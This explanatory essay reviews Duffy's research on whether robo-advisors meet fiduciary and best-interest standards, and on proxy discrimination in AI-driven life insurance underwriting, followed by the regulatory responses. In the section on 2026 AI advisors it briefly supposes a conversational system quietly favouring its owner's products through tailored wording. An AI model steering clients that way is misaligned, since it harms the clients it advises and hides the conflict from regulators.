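Duffy returned to automated systems in 2021, eight years after the self-driving car article, this time in her own industry. A bad recommendation from investment software leaves the client with less money than they should have had, and unlike a car crash, the loss may go unnoticed. Whether the client has a claim depends on the standard of conduct that applies to the firm behind the software.

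In 2021, Duffy and Steve Parrish, a colleague at the College, published *You Say Fiduciary, I Say Binary* in the Hastings Business Law Journal. They asked whether robo-advisors can meet the two main American standards.

### The fiduciary and best-interest standards

Investment advisors, who manage clients' money or advise on it for a fee, are fiduciaries. In *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a Columbia Law Review note, Ji (2017) traces this status to a Supreme Court case about an advisory firm that bought shares, recommended them to its clients, and sold its own once the price had risen. An advisor's duty of care requires advice that suits the client's circumstances, and the duty of loyalty requires full disclosure of any important conflict of interest, so that the client can decide whether to accept it.

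Brokers, who mostly carry out trades, must meet a separate standard under Regulation Best Interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, brought it into force in June 2020. A broker who recommends an investment must act in the customer's best interest and may not put his own interest first. Duffy and Parrish call this standard "fiduciary-like".

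The biggest practical difference between a broker's duty and an advisor's is how long it lasts. If a client buys a fund on her broker's recommendation and two years later it no longer suits her, the broker generally has no duty to notice, but an advisor who manages her account continuously does.

People also disagree about how strict the broker's standard is. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2023), the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard complains that the regulation lets brokers consider their own interests when they give advice and hasn't improved that advice. The institute campaigns for a single fiduciary standard, so it is not neutral. *Why Robinhood Is Not a Fiduciary*, a law journal note, argues that the stricter duty doesn't fit app-based brokers such as Robinhood, partly because they have no discretion over their customers' money.

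### Limited advice and whole plans

Duffy and Parrish found that robo-advisors can meet the fiduciary standard when they give advice of limited scope, and the best-interest standard in most cases. They doubted that robo-advisors meet the fiduciary standard for comprehensive advice, such as an estate plan, a retirement plan or the management of all a client's wealth.

Ruth's $50,000 shows why the scope matters. If she only wants to invest it until she retires, she can fill in a questionnaire about her age, income, savings and tolerance for losses, and the software can choose a sensible mix of cheap index funds. But a standard questionnaire would probably miss most of what her estate plan needs to cover. Ruth has a second husband, a son from her first marriage, an old life insurance policy that may still name her first husband, and a brother who could lose his means-tested disability benefits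 if he inherited money directly.

The authors proposed rule changes under which regulators would recommend the services for which robo-advisors suit clients at least as well as human advisors do, and prohibit robo-advisors from performing services for which they are ill-suited.

The second proposal is more radical because American securities law usually relies on disclosure, as the SEC's 2017 guidance on robo-advisors did. According to Citibank's summary of the guidance, a firm whose software ignores clients' taxes and debts, for example, should tell them that it isn't providing a comprehensive financial plan. Most clients don't read disclosures, and a ban would protect them. But someone would have to decide where limited advice ends, and retirement saving, the most common reason to use a robo-advisor, is a borderline case.

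### Care or loyalty?

Ji had already argued that critics of robo-advisors were worrying about the wrong duty. The critics said questionnaires miss important facts, that nobody checks the answers, and that software can't calm a client who wants to sell everything in a crash. In one of their better examples, software that sells one spouse's investments at a loss to save tax may produce a loss the couple can't use, because it has no information about the other spouse's accounts. In 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator said that fully automated advisors "may be inherently unable" to meet their fiduciary obligations.

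Ji replied that the law has never demanded so much of human advisors. The SEC requires no qualifications, and it brings cases over unsuitable advice only when the advice is very bad, such as telling cautious clients to buy speculative shares with borrowed money. It also lets an advisor prepare a one-off plan, or advise on part of a portfolio and disclaim responsibility for the rest. A robo-advisor can limit its service in the same way if the client understands the limits.

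Ji's argument is compatible with most of Duffy and Parrish's conclusions. It works because the client has agreed to a narrow service, so it gives little help to a firm that sells software as a complete retirement or estate plan.

Ji was more worried about loyalty. A firm can build its own conflict of interest into the algorithm and affect every client, whereas a commission tempts only some human advisors. The main example was Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which charged no advisory fee but kept 7% to 30% of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank profited by earning more on the cash than it paid in interest. The financial firm Raymond James estimated that clients could be losing the equivalent of up to 0.75% a year, or $375 on Ruth's $50,000.

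Ji proposed that the firm disclose a "shadow commission", which is the return it would expect if the algorithm served only the client minus the return it expects from the actual algorithm. If those returns were 6% and 5.6%, Ruth would see a charge of 0.4%, or $200 a year, on a service advertised as free. Ji rejected a ban on such conflicts because firms like Schwab would then have no reason to offer the service.

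Part of Ji's case is inconsistent. As a fallback, Ji argues that clients can validly agree to a weaker duty of care, partly because firms must fully disclose their conflicts of interest. But Ji later says that these clients are unsophisticated and that the disclosures don't make clear how the conflicts affect them, in which case their consent would do little to justify the weaker duty.

But Ji was right about Schwab. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to clients. The companies hadn't disclosed that, by their own analyses, the cash allocations would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. Only days earlier, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action over the same allocations, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M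 Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022).

The two rule changes that Duffy and Parrish proposed would not have prevented this. Choosing a mix of investments is the kind of limited advice they thought software could give.

### AI advisors in 2026

The robo-advisors of 2021 mostly applied fixed rules to a client's answers, and many still do. In the College report *Trust and the Client's Intent to Use Financial Tools that Utilize AI*, Pattit describes most personal finance tools as using traditional AI, which is often rules-based, but says newer ones can process text, voice, images and video.

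The 2021 judgement still seems right for the older kind of tool, but it is much weaker for the newer kind. A current AI model can ask Ruth about her family, read her will and her old insurance policy, and point out that they conflict. That answers much of the complaint about generic advice, although a firm selling whole plans would still need to show that its system does this reliably. A list of prohibited services drawn up in 2021 might now be keeping useful advice from people who can't afford a lawyer. It would be better to make permission depend on how a system performs in tests.

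Conflicts of interest may have become harder to police. An outsider can see that a portfolio is 30% cash, but a conversational system could favour its owner's products through emphasis and wording that vary by client. Ji's shadow commission would also be difficult to calculate without a fixed formula to compare against. Lightbourne (2017), in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, expected existing law to become inadequate for machine-learning advisors and proposed alternative liability schemes for them.

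### Why life insurers want AI

Duffy's other work on AI began the same year with *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance* (Filabi and Duffy 2021), a white paper for the College on the use of AI in underwriting. She wrote it with Azish Filabi, who runs the College's Cary M. Maguire Center for Ethics in Financial Services. In January 2022 they published a longer academic version, *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (Filabi and Duffy 2022), in the *Journal of Insurance Regulation*. They argued that existing rules on unfair discrimination can't adequately regulate the new sources of data.

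Insurers have a respectable case for treating people differently. If a company charges smokers and non-smokers the same price, non-smokers can find a cheaper policy elsewhere. The company is left with the smokers and has to raise its price, which drives away more of the healthier customers. Sayre (2022) writes that life insurers keep refining how they select risks partly because of this problem, known as adverse selection, and partly because they could put applicants in the wrong risk class. Pricing by risk also rewards people who give up dangerous habits.

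The industry also argues that AI could bring in customers it has served badly. Software can replace some blood tests and medical checks, which makes small policies cheaper to sell. The white paper treats this argument as a serious one, and notes that Black households are more likely than White ones to own life insurance but have smaller policies. Its text says the policies are about a third smaller, but the survey in its footnote found median cover of $50,000 for Black respondents and $150,000 for White respondents, which makes them two-thirds smaller. The two groups' median incomes differed by only about $4,700.

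Cheaper online policies may not reach everyone. The white paper cites Pew figures showing that 79% of White households had broadband, compared with 66% of Black and 61% of Hispanic households.

### Proxy discrimination

Filabi and Duffy's main worry was proxy discrimination. In the white paper, they borrow a definition from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which a seemingly neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the insurer at least partly *because* it does so.

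Smoking may be more common in one ethnic group than another, but it kills people in both, so an insurer that charges smokers more is not using smoking merely as a substitute for ethnicity. Criminal records are more troublesome. The white paper points out that Black Americans have received disproportionately severe sentences, so a criminal record may partly indicate an applicant's race.

Suppose an insurer has 500 applicants in group A and 500 in group B. In a year, 2% of group A and 1% of group B die. The insurer's software flags 200 people in A and 50 in B based on their shopping history. Within each group, flagged people are no more likely to die than anyone else.

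| | People | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, group A | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Flagged, group B | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| **All flagged** | **250** | **4.5** | **1.8%** |
| Not flagged, group A | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Not flagged, group B | 450 | 4.5 | 1% |
| **All not flagged** | **750** | **10.5** | **1.4%** |

The flag contains no information about health. Flagged people die more often only because 80% of them belong to group A. An insurer that sees only the two totals will still conclude that the flag predicts death, and if there are enough applicants to rule out chance, an actuary could defend the flag as statistically sound.

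If the insurer sells one-year policies worth $100,000 and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, flagged applicants pay $1,800 and the others $1,400. A flagged person in group B pays $1,800 for cover that costs the insurer $1,000. On average, people in A pay $1,560 and people in B pay $1,440. Without the flag, everyone would pay $1,500. This one flag creates a gap of $120 between the groups, which is 12% of the $1,000 gap that would exist if the insurer could price by group openly. A system that combines hundreds of such factors could recreate much more of that gap without anyone at the company intending it.

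Checking whether the flag still predicts anything within each group would show whether it is only a proxy for group membership. Life insurers can't easily run this test for race because they no longer collect racial data. Filabi and Duffy suggest that an independent body could hold the data and run the tests, which would also protect insurers from accusations of misusing the data.

### Why the existing rules miss it

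Congress left insurance regulation mainly to the states in 1945. States usually require that rates not be "unfairly discriminatory", which means insurers can't use factors unrelated, or only remotely related, to risk. The flag in the example would probably pass, since 1.8% is clearly higher than 1.4%. Filabi and Duffy point out that there is no standard for how well a factor must predict risk.

In the white paper's survey of states and territories, only 24% prohibited life insurers from using race as an underwriting factor, although insurers no longer use it. Only 2% prohibited the use of postal codes, which can be a good proxy for race, and 98% expressly permitted the use of gender.

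It is also hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a data company attaches a stranger's criminal conviction to Maria's file. A software developer's system weighs the conviction heavily, and an insurer turns Maria down. She is entitled to an explanation from the insurer, but the insurer may not know which fact mattered, because the developer keeps the algorithm secret. Insurance regulators don't supervise the developer.

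Much like the owner of a self-driving car, the insurer would have to answer for software that somebody else wrote, but it has more bargaining power than a car owner. The white paper suggests model contracts that would set out the developer's responsibilities, with outside auditors checking that the developer meets them.

### Standards, certificates and audits

The 2022 article proposes national standards for these systems, certificates for systems built to those standards, and periodic audits of their results. A self-regulatory organisation, run by the industry under official supervision, would oversee the certificates and audits. It would work with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. The states would keep the power to punish violations.

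The American College of Financial Services' *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (2021), a summary of this research, explains what the standards would cover:

- **Accuracy.** Insurers would check data for errors and bias.
- **Significance.** A factor that causes the risk would be acceptable. Any other factor would need to reach an agreed level of accuracy and predictive power.
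- **Target outcomes.** Insurers would compare results, such as the share of applicants who receive an offer, across demographic groups.

The significance test wouldn't necessarily catch the flag in the example, because people with the flag die almost 30% more often than people without it, which might well exceed the agreed level. To catch it, regulators would have to require that a factor predict deaths *within* each group. The target outcomes would be more likely to reveal the problem, especially if the insurer refused everyone with a flag, since it would then turn away 40% of group A and 10% of group B. But the choice of target is partly political. One option in the summary is to use an insurer's rates from before it adopted AI, which could preserve any unfairness in those rates.

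An obvious weakness of self-regulation is that insurers would have a large say in the standards meant to restrain them. The paper does at least favor independent audits over self-audits, which would leave companies to report their own discrimination.

The white paper also suggests limiting AI to burial policies or policies below a certain value, while a committee reviews larger ones for possible discrimination. This would limit the insurer's losses from a bad decision, but poorer customers tend to buy the small policies, so the people the authors most want to protect would get the least human review.

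### What regulators have done

Some regulation came before the article. In 2019, New York told life insurers not to use new kinds of data unless they could establish that the result wasn't unfairly discriminatory, and made them responsible for checking their suppliers' claims. In 2021, Colorado passed a broader law directing its insurance commissioner to write rules requiring insurers to show that their algorithms don't discriminate unfairly.

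Duffy and Filabi presented the article in March 2022 to a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which drafts model laws for the states, as they describe in *State Insurance Legislators at the Forefront of Regulating AI* (2022). Rhode Island's House of Representatives was considering a bill similar to Colorado's at the time.

Colorado began regulating insurers' use of outside consumer data with life insurance. Sidley's *Scrutiny of the Use of AI by Life Insurers Is Increasing* (2023), a law firm's briefing, describes a draft regulation on such data, which can include credit scores and social media habits. The state adopted a final version later that year, requiring life insurers that use the data to have a system for managing the risk of discrimination. In December 2023 the NAIC issued a model bulletin in which it asked insurers to keep a written programme for their use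 of AI, including systems they buy from others. New York issued more detailed guidance on testing in July 2024.

These measures overlap with Filabi and Duffy's proposals, especially on testing and on responsibility for suppliers, but they leave most of the work to each insurer and create no national certificate. The overlap is not good evidence that the article influenced regulators, because it is unclear whether any regulator has cited it, and regulators, insurers and academics were all discussing similar ideas at the time.

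AI underwriting has spread unevenly. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon-Affat, 2026) reports the views of an expert panel convened by the Society of Actuaries. The panel found that AI was already producing value, but how much depended heavily on an insurer's data, its procedures and its underwriters' skill with the tools. It also thought the technology's future would depend on whether the industry could combine speed with explainability and innovation with governance, which were among Filabi and Duffy's concerns five years earlier.

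### Duffy's more recent work on AI

Duffy's latest dated work on AI appears to be a presentation with Filabi at a College conference in April 2024. The American College of Financial Services' *Insights and Highlights* (2024) shows that they still recommended standards, certificates and audits, but now focused on the details of testing. They contrasted rules that let insurers devise their own tests with an objective rule, such as a 5% threshold for racial disparities. If such a rule compared average premiums, the flag in the example would fail, because group A pays about 8% more than group B. Duffy and Filabi left open who should choose the test and how much insurers should tell customers about their data.

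The American College of Financial Services' *2024 Report to Philanthropic Partners* mentions two further AI articles that Filabi co-authored but does not name the other authors. Duffy's faculty page at the College lists discrimination in AI-based underwriting first among her research subjects, ahead of her prize-winning work on Social Security.
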